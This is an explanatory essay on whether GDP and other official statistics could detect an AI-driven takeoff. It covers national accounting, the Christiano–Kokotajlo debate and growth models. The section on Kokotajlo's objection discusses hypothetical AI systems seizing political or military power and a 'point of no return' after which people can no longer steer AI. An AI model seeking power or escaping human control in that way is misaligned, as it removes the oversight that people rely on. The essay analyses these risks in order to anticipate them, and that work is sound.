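# Could official economic statistics detect an AI-driven takeoff in time to act?

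## AI takeoff and the basics of national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of how much an economy produces. Statistical agencies calculate it from the national accounts, the official figures on production, spending and income, and governments and central banks use it when setting budgets, taxes and interest rates. In the United States, those figures have looked ordinary through most of the AI boom. Real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, grew 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Real Gross Domestic Product*, as of March 2026). Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American AI output grew more than 2,000 percent a year over the same two years, after adjusting for how much better and cheaper AI systems had become.

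The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, but anyone who wants early warning of an AI-driven acceleration needs to know why they differ. Korinek and McKelvey, of the University of Virginia and the Bank of Canada, give two reasons. First, businesses take time to adopt a new technology, so most of the effect on the wider economy may still lie ahead. Second, statisticians designed the national accounts around human production, which makes the output of AI systems hard to pick out. Korinek and McKelvey worry that AI's share of the economy could grow faster than agencies can develop statistics to track it, though they do not argue that mismeasurement is already large enough to move headline GDP much.

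### Three forms of takeoff

An AI takeoff is a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of technical progress, economic growth or both. The term covers several developments that could happen years apart or nearly together, and they would affect official statistics in very different ways.

One form of takeoff is an acceleration of AI research inside the laboratories. AI systems write code, design and run experiments, and help build their successors, so that a year's progress takes a few months. A laboratory could in principle speed up its research this way with the same staff and chips. GDP would barely move until the laboratory sold something new or bought more equipment.

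The AI industry can also grow faster as a business, by installing more chips, building more data centers and selling more AI services. The 2,000 percent estimate refers to this kind of growth. It gives official statistics more to measure, because it requires construction, electricity and server shipments. But if the industry is still small, even fast growth may barely change a national total.

In its broadest form, takeoff means that the whole economy grows faster year after year, producing more housing, medical care, machinery and everything else. This is the only form of takeoff that GDP measures directly.

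It is uncertain how much growth in the AI industry would spread to the rest of the economy. Computer chips and the internet also improved very quickly, but Korinek and McKelvey point out that their benefits had to pass through human work and attention, which limited their effect on the economy as a whole. Earlier technologies assisted labor, but AI may come to replace it, which would weaken that limit. This argument depends on AI systems becoming useful for most kinds of work, including physical work. Korinek and McKelvey also concede that high scores on standardized tests, which they use to adjust AI services for quality, are an uncertain guide to economic value. Laboratories and chip makers could therefore grow rapidly for some time while the rest of the economy grows at its usual pace.

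### How statisticians build GDP

The notes to FRED's quarterly *Real Gross Domestic Product* define GDP as the value of what the economy produces, minus the value of what producers use up in making it. GDP also equals total spending by consumers, investors and government, plus exports minus imports, according to the same notes. A third way to measure it is to add up the incomes that people and firms earn from production.

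An economy of three firms can illustrate the equality. A server maker sells a $40 server to an AI company. The AI company runs a model on the server and sells $50 worth of answers to an accounting firm. The accounting firm uses the answers to prepare tax returns, which it sells to households for $100. For simplicity, the firms buy nothing else from one another.

| Firm | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added | Wages | Profits |
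|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $40 | $0 | $40 | $25 | $15 |
| AI company | $50 | $0 | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| Accounting firm | $100 | $50 | $50 | $35 | $15 |
| Whole economy | $190 | $50 | $140 | $70 | $70 |

The answers are an intermediate input, which is a good or service that a firm uses up within the period to make something else. Value added is the value of what a producer sells minus the value of what it buys from others to make it. The accounting firm's value added is $100 minus $50, or $50. Adding up the value added of all three firms gives a GDP of $140.

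The server gets different treatment. It will go on working for years, so statisticians class its purchase as investment, which is spending on assets that producers use over several periods, and they do not subtract it from the AI company's sales. On the spending side, then, households spend $100 on consumption and the AI company spends $40 on investment, which again makes $140. The incomes come to the same sum, with $70 in wages and $70 in profits. (The AI company's profit of $40 is a gross figure, before any allowance for wear on the server.)

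Gross output is the total sales of producers, including sales to other producers. Here it is $190. It exceeds GDP because it counts the $50 of answers twice, once when the AI company sells them and again in the price of the tax returns. Gross output also depends on how firms are organized. If the accounting firm bought the AI company and both kept working as before, the sale of answers would disappear, gross output would fall to $140, and GDP would stay the same.

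Statisticians also subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If the server had come from abroad, the AI company's $40 would still count as investment, but subtracting $40 of imports would cancel it out, leaving GDP at $100. A country can therefore spend heavily on foreign AI equipment without the purchase itself adding to its GDP.

These totals can grow at quite different rates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US Commerce Department agency that compiles the national accounts, reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth a full year would bring at that quarter's pace. In the second quarter of 2026, real GDP grew at a rate of 2.2 percent and real gross output at 5.0 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The gap was widest in private services, where gross output rose 6.0 percent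 and value added 2.5 percent, so firms' use of intermediate inputs must have grown faster than their value added. Heavy buying of AI services would produce this pattern, but so would a wave of ordinary outsourcing, and the totals alone don't show which it was.

BEA publishes the income total as gross domestic income (GDI). In principle GDI equals GDP, but BEA estimates the two from different sources and they rarely match exactly. For that same quarter, BEA raised its estimate of real GDI growth from 2.2 to 2.6 percent in September 2026, and two months later BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) cut the figure to 2.3 percent. A discrepancy of a few tenths of a point is thus normal, and a warning system should not treat one as meaningful.

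### Real growth, nominal growth and deflators

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when firms produce more and also when they charge more. Real GDP removes the price changes, so its growth reflects a change in quantities. To calculate it, statisticians divide spending in current dollars by a price index called a deflator. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* puts nominal growth in 2025 at 5.0 percent and real growth at 2.1 percent. Dividing 1.050 by 1.021 gives 1.028, so prices across the economy rose by about 2.8 percent.

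The choice of deflator matters most for products that change quickly. Suppose everyone in the three-firm economy spends the same in the second year as in the first, but the $40 server now does twice as much computing. Nominal GDP stays at $140. If statisticians treat the new server as the same machine at the same price, real GDP also stays flat. If they instead make a quality adjustment, which counts a better product at an unchanged price as cheaper, the measured price of a unit of computing halves and real investment doubles.

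How much that adds to real GDP depends on which year's prices one uses. Production rises 29 percent at the first year's prices, from $140 to $180, and 17 percent at the second year's prices, from $120 to $140. BEA uses the Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the two results, here 22 percent. The same invoices can therefore yield growth of zero or 22 percent, depending on one judgement about the quality of a server.

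In a real economy the effect is far smaller, because a product adds roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of GDP to overall growth. A product that makes up half a percent of GDP and doubles within a year adds about half a percentage point. Intermediate inputs, such as the AI answers in the example, add nothing directly, however fast their quality improves. They raise measured GDP only to the extent that the firms buying them produce more or better goods and services for final customers.

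Computer sales had little effect on GDP growth in 2024 and 2025. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product Excluding Final Sales of Computers* grew 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, the same as total real GDP to one decimal place. This is weak evidence about AI's contribution, because the series still includes software and data-center buildings, and imported machines cancel out of GDP anyway. But it does show that a boom in one kind of equipment can leave headline growth almost unchanged.

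### Which agencies publish the figures

BEA produces the main totals: GDP, GDI and, for each industry, value added, gross output and intermediate inputs. It builds them largely from data that others gather. The sources BEA (2026) listed for its 2026 annual revision include the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, Internal Revenue Service tax statistics, and National Science Foundation surveys of what businesses and other institutions spend on research.

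The Census Bureau also publishes trade data, including figures for advanced technology products. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the consumer and producer price indices, from which BEA takes many of its deflators. BLS also collects data on employment and wages by occupation and measures the capital and labor that each industry uses. BEA (2026) combines those capital and labor measures with its own industry figures in a joint account of the sources of US growth. The April 2026 edition goes up to 2024. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes electricity data, including the prices that Korinek and McKelvey use to estimate what AI data centers pay for power.

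None of these agencies has a line for AI in the national accounts. Highfill and Samuels acknowledge this in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* and try to infer AI's effect from the industry figures. Their main model associates AI with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results were less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI had become pervasive. Estimates this sensitive to an assumption can inform research, but a government could hardly act on them in an emergency.

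The gap comes from the way the accounts sort products. BEA uses supply and use tables, which track thousands of product categories from the industries that make them to the customers who buy them. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that the tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have a single category for engineering services. AI production is spread across chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and research and development, and BEA's figures for each combine it with other production. BEA sometimes measures scattered activity in a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that follows the methods of the main accounts. It has made one for the digital economy, which it estimated at 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. To make one for AI, it would have to decide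 which products count and then find outside data to separate them from the rest. Highfill and colleagues, who all work at BEA, expect that new government surveys for this purpose would take many years.

### What makes an indicator useful

Until such statistics exist, a warning system must rely on indirect indicators. A useful indicator moves early, moves for the right reason, is published soon and is hard to confuse with an ordinary boom. Headline GDP is a good first test because its latest reading looks, at first sight, like the start of a takeoff. In November 2026 BEA raised its estimate of real third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent at an annual rate. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the upgrade to consumer spending and to stronger business investment, driven by the AI buildout and software.

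An early indicator has to change before the event that matters. GDP growth cannot be an early indicator of faster growth in the whole economy, because it measures that growth. At best, it could be an early indicator of a later event.

A statistic can move for reasons connected with AI without showing that AI is raising output. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not the models it later runs prove productive. Part of the investment in the third quarter was a bet on AI's future output, and the resulting growth would look much the same if that bet were about to fail.

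The delay in publishing a figure includes the time it takes for revisions to settle. The 4.3 percent figure came out eight weeks after the quarter ended and differed from the first estimate by nearly a percentage point. The second-quarter estimate had risen by 0.7 points between its second and third versions.

GDP is weakest at distinguishing an AI takeoff from an ordinary boom. In Brown's chart, the quarterly growth rate rose from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent in the next quarter, and was back at 0.2 percent by the end of the year. With swings that large, one quarter at 4.3 percent is unremarkable. To pass this part of the test, an indicator would have to move in a way that high consumer spending, easy credit or a surge in construction could not cause without advances in AI.

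## Which event a warning must come before

Whether a warning comes in time depends on which event it must come before. In the debate about AI takeoff, that event is often either a sharp acceleration of economic growth or the point after which governments and developers can no longer steer what AI does. The second could happen without showing up in GDP.

### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known economic test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Under his definition, as quoted by the research project AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expected a slow takeoff.

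If output doubles in n years at a steady rate g, then (1 + g)ⁿ = 2. Doubling in four years therefore requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At the 2.1 percent rate the US economy grew in 2025, doubling would take 33 years. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would mean growth at about nine times that rate.

Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He also expected AI powerful enough to produce perhaps 50 percent growth to exist for some years before AI that could produce 100 percent. If so, growth would leave its normal range well before the most powerful systems arrived, and a delay of a few months in publishing GDP would matter little.

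Even then, the warning could be short. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* notes that AI may have no major effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. A commenter on the post offered a simple model in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. If human output stays constant and AI output starts at about 1 percent of it, total output grows by 2, 7, 20, 50 and 100 percent in successive years. With a little ordinary growth in human output, this passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. But the 7 percent year, the first that looks clearly abnormal, ends only two years before the doubling year begins.

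If AI output instead grew tenfold a year from the same start, total growth would be 9, 82 and 450 percent in successive years. That takeoff would count as fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of 2,000 percent a year is a 21-fold annual rise, though it doesn't show how much human work AI could replace.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It might come when a developer deploys a dangerous system, when training finishes, or years earlier. He thought people would probably lose influence gradually.

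Kokotajlo argued that advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but that different abilities could be responsible for each, and each has its own lag. Anyone who expects the two to coincide must show that the abilities and the lags match. He allowed that growth might accelerate first, but said nobody should count on it and described several ways it might not.

GDP could fail to give warning if all the strategically important skills are closely related, because AI would then acquire them almost together and growth would speed up only afterwards. Progress so far has been less even. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes rapid advances in cognitive tasks and slower ones in robotics. GDP could still fail to give warning if progress is uneven, because the dangerous skills could come before the ones that raise growth.

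AI systems might also seize political or military power before they transform the economy. Kokotajlo thought the skills for a takeover might be easier to develop, and that a takeover might take less time than building factories and displacing established firms. It might also need far fewer copies of the system. An AI that costs $1 million a day could guide a political faction, but AI must be cheaper than workers to automate ordinary jobs.

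A rough calculation suggests that cost alone could keep an AI system from being a useful worker until several years after it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo imagined a human-level system costing $10,000 per hour of thought. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. At that pace, the price would take between seven and eight years to fall to $50 an hour, although better chips would shorten the wait. The weaker step in the argument is the takeover itself, which requires an AI that seeks power and institutions that fail to stop it, and economic data has no bearing on either condition.

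People could bring about the same result with less capable AI. A company or government that dismissed the risks might use its systems to win the argument and continue, or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that a society could no longer deal with the problem. Either could happen without economic growth, but both are poor targets for a warning system because they have no clear date and people can sometimes reverse a bad decision.

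In a cold war between great powers, governments might keep their best AI off the market, and growth would stay normal because nobody could buy the technology. The inputs would be harder to hide than the output, because these governments would still need chips, buildings and electricity, and some of those purchases would appear in investment and trade figures.

Kokotajlo also thought it might be easier to cause a catastrophe than to speed up world growth. He judged that dozens of actors could already cause a catastrophe but that none could speed up growth, by which he later said he meant raising it to about 9 percent a year or more. This route is the hardest to dismiss because a single dangerous skill would be enough.

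In his last route, AI tools might speed up research so much that laboratories would have built several better generations of products by the time one generation had lifted growth above 3 percent. One of those later generations could be dangerous enough to cross the point of no return. How likely this is depends on how much AI research can speed up further AI research, which growth theory can help to determine.

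Kokotajlo cited the historical precedent of European empires, which ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world growth took off only with the Industrial Revolution. A commenter replied that growth in the leading countries had already sped up, citing Britain, where population growth rose from 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the precedent and that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than world GDP.

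### Could investment give earlier notice?

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in a written exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, expected GDP to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that regulation and slow institutions limit growth more than technology does. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if approval still takes months.

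Christiano's answer relied on investment. He expected that before the most dangerous systems existed, spending on automating AI research would reach hundreds of billions of dollars, chip production would expand hugely, and the prices of its inputs would rise sharply. He did not expect steel output to rise, because manufacturers would shift capacity toward computers. The signs he did expect could come well before faster growth in the whole economy, but like any investment boom, they could rest on false hopes. Yudkowsky pointed out that the value of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel.

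Another post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, suggests that governments might keep powerful AI out of housing and medicine, so that it existed for years without making everyone richer. The post also raises the question of which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. Counts of workers by occupation would be a better place to look than GDP.

Christiano still had a reason to expect growth first. According to Kokotajlo, he thought AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy each generation before a substantially better one appeared.

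### What growth theory says about the order

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of automation. In automated production, machines do the work of making goods, including more machines. In automated research, machines make discoveries, including ways to improve themselves.

For production, take the extreme case in which machines can replace workers completely:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, A is the productivity of machines, and B is the productivity of workers. A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.5 and owners reinvest 40 percent of what the machines make, the stock grows 20 percent a year before subtracting wear. That is close to Christiano's four-year doubling, and it requires no further improvement in technology. Workers' share of income falls toward zero as machines multiply. If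 A rises too, the growth rate keeps rising. A government could hardly miss this form of takeoff in GDP or in the split of income between labor and capital.

Research is harder to judge. In a standard model, technology grows at a rate proportional to L^λ / A^β, where A is now the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder discoveries become as technology advances. Once machines do the research, the research workforce grows with the capital stock, which grows with technology. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates without limit if λ is larger than β.

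Trammell and Korinek review estimates of λ/β that vary widely. For the whole economy, the ratio is about one third, so automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate only from a third of population growth to half of it, apart from a temporary burst. In semiconductors the ratio may be about 5, and in software it appears to exceed 1. Runaway progress could therefore start in software and chips while most industries carried on as before.

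The hardware for a large research workforce may already exist. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world's human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. Their figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power, but it suggests that chip data alone cannot show when the event occurs, because the missing piece would be software.

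### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of research in one model. In its model, growth becomes explosive (the growth rate keeps rising) if two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns to research. In the technological loop, advances in one field help another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run more software research. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research.

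A version with a single research sector, which Trammell and Korinek set out and Davidson and colleagues generalize, makes the balance explicit:

ξ / (1 − α) > β

The exponent α is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital, and ξ is the percentage rise in the speed of research from the same increase. β is again the drag from harder discoveries. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the economic loop in which better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again.

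Suppose β is 1 and ξ is 0.6. If α is one third, the left side is 0.9 and growth does not explode. If automation raises α to one half, the left side becomes 1.2 and growth does explode. Modest automation outside research can therefore be enough to make growth explosive.

Davidson and colleagues find something similar when they calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, but in the model the conditions for an explosion are already in place while the change in other sectors is small enough that it could be mistaken for ordinary technical progress.

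Several recent papers ask whether research would accelerate this way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that shortages of training data or of computing power for experiments could slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects the common assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing. AI companies already report faster internal research, but these reports don't show that the process can sustain itself.

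*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a ratio of feedback strength to the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio is below 1, each round of improvement contributes less to the next. The threshold does not correspond to any fixed level of AI ability, so a test score could not serve as the warning. Laboratories that share improvements can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone, so a regulator that examined them one at a time could miss the crossing.

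The starting point also affects how much time a warning can give. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, an earlier forecast, Davidson gave a 50 percent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. He gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from 20 to 100 percent of AI research tasks that quickly. He expected research to be ahead of the wider economy, so a period measured by research tasks would start sooner.

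### The case for a slow and visible takeoff

The main opposing argument is that bottlenecks will hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links".

For example, suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and its output is proportional to 1 / (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Y₁₀), where each Y is the amount of one task done. If AI makes five of the tasks unlimited and the others stay the same, output only doubles. If AI makes nine unlimited, output rises tenfold. Workers could move to the remaining tasks, which would make both gains larger. The biggest gains come last, so even remarkable AI could have a modest effect on GDP for a long time.

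Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 depended on extending machines to more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model is only 2.5 percent by 2075. In a much faster case, where the whole economy develops as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply, reports that growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040, a rate that would double output in less than six years. Governments would therefore see growth figures rise for a decade or more before income became infinite.

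The dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and describe their use of ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated as "heroic". Another critique, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), cites figures from an earlier version in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. The reply's author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner. The timing depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

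Slow growth would not settle Kokotajlo's objection. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its risks arrive sooner, because an economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, but an attacker has to break only one. His example is someone using a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

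### Choosing the event

Nobody can be sure whether a loss of control or an economic acceleration would come first. A system designed to warn before a loss of control would still give notice of an acceleration that came later, but one that waited for GDP to accelerate might give its warning too late to act on. Loss of control is therefore the safer event to design for, although it is also the one official statistics are least able to measure.

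| Form of takeoff | Event the warning must precede | Data that could show it first | What GDP could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research inside laboratories | AI research sustains its own acceleration, and people can no longer steer it | Laboratory records of the tasks AI performs, research output per unit of computing, and the length of development cycles | Probably no warning |
| Rapid growth of the AI industry | Developers install enough computing power that limits on new chips come too late | Chip orders and imports, data-center construction, electricity use | A weak signal, easy to confuse with an investment boom |
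| Faster growth of the whole economy | Workers' share of income collapses before governments have another way to support people | The capital share, employment by occupation, productivity by industry | About two years before the first one-year doubling if AI output triples annually; much longer if bottlenecks persist |

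## How intermediate goods, in-house production and free services hide AI output

Some of the activities that could change first in a takeoff, such as research inside laboratories and trade between AI companies, have little effect on GDP because of three accounting rules. Statisticians subtract the goods and services that producers use up, value what a firm makes for itself by what it cost to produce, and leave out what people use for free. There are sound reasons for each rule, but they all leave gaps in measured output, some much larger than others.

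### Intermediate goods

Statisticians subtract intermediate inputs to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose two AI companies each sell $10 of services to final customers and $10 to the other. A year later, their final sales are the same, but each now sells $100 of services to the other. GDP includes only their combined final sales of $20 in both years.

| | Sales to each other | Final sales | Gross output | Intermediate inputs | GDP |
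|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $20 | $20 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Second year | $200 | $20 | $220 | $200 | $20 |

Each company's value added is $10 in both years ($20 minus $10, then $110 minus $100), so GDP stays at $20 even though gross output rises more than fivefold.

GDP should stay flat if the companies have only divided up old work. For example, if each used to test its own code and they now test each other's, the same work generates more invoices. Two companies could also inflate their sales as much as they liked by billing each other for nothing useful, but subtracting intermediate purchases keeps those sales from raising GDP.

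But the companies may really have expanded. Their AI agents might do ten times as much debugging and simulation for each other without yet producing anything more for customers. GDP would still correctly measure what the economy delivers to final users, but it would not show the tenfold increase in the work AI systems were doing.

The result changes if the companies use the services to build something that lasts. BEA counts research and the writing of long-lived software as investment and values the results at what they cost to produce. If all the services in the example go into such projects, the two companies together create assets worth $20 in the first year and $200 in the second, and GDP rises from $40 to $220. The invoices are the same as before, so whether GDP shows the expansion depends on whether the companies report their purchases as research or as running costs.

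Much everyday use of AI is a running cost. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) describe a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. They treat the license as an intermediate input because it is so short. Gross output is $125 and GDP is $100, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the software company $75. GDP includes the AI company's value added, but the total is no larger than if the software company had written the program by hand and charged the same. Any productivity gain goes into the software company's profit, where nobody can separate it from the rest.

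Some AI hardware gets similar treatment. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its methods handbook, BEA assigns semiconductors entirely to intermediate use. That works when a manufacturer builds a chip into a product and sells it, but not when a cloud company buys chips for its own data center. In a note quoted by Slashdot, Goldman Sachs estimated that this rule, together with a similar treatment of the cloud services used to train and support AI models, might understate the effect of AI investment on real GDP by about $100 billion, or roughly 0.3 percent of GDP. If the gap built up over two or three years, it lowered measured annual growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

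No comparable estimate exists for the AI services that ordinary businesses buy. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note that statistical agencies do not identify these purchases because their surveys group them with other software services. In two British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys rarely record how much AI a firm uses or what it pays for it. Coyle and Poquiz compare the problem to the arrival of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs, had they existed, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but an observer would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see the factory system.

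### Replacing a $10,000 service with $10 of AI

*AI Dark Output*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that AI can make GDP fall while the same work gets done. It imagines a company that used to buy a $10,000 human-resources service and now does the work itself with $10 of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. It concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990.

This is wrong for a business buyer, at least at first. Suppose the company sells $50,000 of goods to households and the firms buy nothing else from one another.

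| Value added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-resources provider | $10,000 | $0 |
| AI company | $0 | $10 |
| Company that needs the service | $40,000 | $49,990 |
| GDP | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The provider loses its $10,000, but the buyer's costs fall by $9,990 and its profit rises by the same amount. Households still pay $50,000 for the goods, so nominal GDP is unchanged. Only the division of income changes, with more going to the buyer's owners and less to the provider's staff.

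Nominal GDP falls once the company passes the saving on. If competition forces it to cut its prices by the full $9,990, households pay $40,010. But real GDP doesn't have to fall, because households get the same goods at a lower price and have $9,990 left to spend on something else. GDP could still drop if the provider's staff didn't find other work and cut their spending, but that would be a genuine slump, not an accounting error.

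The claim does hold for a household. A family that used to pay a lawyer $10,000 and now spends $10 on tokens reduces consumption by $9,990, and no business gains an offsetting profit. Real GDP falls too, because statisticians treat the tokens as a different product, not as a cheaper version of the lawyer's service. SemiAnalysis adds that the measured price of legal services might rise, since lawyers would keep the harder and more expensive cases. The fall in GDP may not last if the family spends its savings elsewhere and the lawyer finds other clients.

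The claim also holds for a business that was buying an asset. Suppose the $10,000 paid for custom software. BEA would have counted the purchase as investment and not subtracted it from the company's sales. If the company now produces equivalent software itself with $10 of tokens, BEA values the investment at $10 under its rules, and GDP falls by $9,990. This exception could matter a lot because programming is one of the main uses of AI. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37 percent of tokens in March 2026, according to figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited by SemiAnalysis.

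According to SemiAnalysis, current AI could substantially assist or take over tasks across the economy with a labor cost of roughly $1.5 trillion, about 5 percent of GDP. SemiAnalysis describes this as exposed labor, not missing output, and says most of its evidence so far shows AI assisting workers. Even if AI took over all of this work, the direct loss to GDP would be only the part that households, governments and investing firms had been buying.

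Coyle and Poquiz expect some losses of this kind. They describe improvements that let people get the same result with fewer recorded transactions as "output-saving technical change", a term from earlier work by Hulten and Nakamura. Analysts who relied on a warning system designed to detect only faster growth could therefore miss an early effect of AI or mistake it for weak demand.

### Production inside the firm

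When a firm writes software or does research for its own use, there is no sale price to record. Leaving the work out would make GDP depend on whether firms bought their software or wrote it themselves. BEA's *NIPA Handbook*, the guide to the US national income and product accounts, explains that BEA instead values this own-account production at the sum of its costs. These include pay, purchased inputs and the use of equipment and buildings.

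To estimate in-house software production, BEA starts with payroll data. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their wages, then halves the result because it assumes they spend about half their time on new or improved software for their employers. It subtracts work on custom software that firms sell, and uses past ratios to add other pay and purchased inputs. For the latest quarters, it extrapolates from employment in four computer-related industries.

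Suppose a bank pays 200 programmers $150,000 each, a total of $30 million. BEA's method counts half of that, and if other costs add another $15 million, it estimates software investment at $30 million. The bank then buys AI coding agents, dismisses half its programmers and produces three times as much software, but the estimate falls to $15 million. The estimate would not reflect the bank's spending on AI until new census data changed the ratio of purchased inputs to pay.

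Investment in own-account software is still small. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* puts it at $97.4 billion in 2024, up from $93.0 billion in 2023. The 2024 figure is a third of a percent of GDP, so if BEA had missed a doubling in the real quantity of this software, it would have understated that year's growth by at most about a third of a percentage point.

BEA also bases its estimates for research on costs. The annual figures come mainly from National Science Foundation surveys, and BEA updates them each quarter with research expenses from the financial reports of publicly traded companies. For the first estimate of each quarter, it relies on what it calls a "judgmental trend". These estimates don't separate out AI research. The foundation asked businesses about their AI research in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported some spending, but it has not asked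 consistently since, according to Highfill and colleagues.

If a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on staff, computing and electricity, and its AI systems then make its research ten times more productive at the same cost, its measured research output in current dollars is still $1 billion. BEA's deflator for research tracks the cost of doing research, with an adjustment for productivity in broad industries rather than in any single laboratory. If research costs rise 3 percent and the adjustment subtracts 1 percentage point, the deflator rises about 2 percent. The laboratory's measured real research output would then fall by about 2 percent, even though its actual output rose tenfold.

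Brookings' *Counting AI* describes the same problem for models already in use. If fine-tuning or better tools double what a model can do while its recorded cost stays flat, official figures understate real output.

Better measurement would help, but perhaps less than expected. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that spending on AI computing power is about $250 billion a year. Suppose that a quarter of this, or 0.2 percent of GDP, pays for research, and that the research becomes ten times more productive. With an ideal price index, real GDP growth calculated with BEA's Fisher formula would be about 1 percentage point higher that year. That is a large contribution from such a small activity, but US growth often varies by about as much from year to year. A tenfold rise in research productivity could therefore look like an ordinary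 good year, even in perfectly measured GDP.

### What changes when trained models are assets

BEA already counts much of the cost of building an AI model as investment in research or software. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that develops its own AI customer-service program, with $50 of research and $50 of software work. GDP rises by $100, which BEA records as the company's operating surplus, a broad measure of profit. Highfill and colleagues do not view AI as a separate type of asset, although the 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest international standard, lists it as a distinct kind of software.

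Other work on AI still counts as a running cost. Brookings mentions curated datasets, prompt libraries and systems for evaluating models. If a firm with $500 million in sales spends $100 million of its own staff's time on such work, reclassifying it as investment raises the firm's measured output to $600 million and adds $100 million to GDP, even though the firm has done nothing differently.

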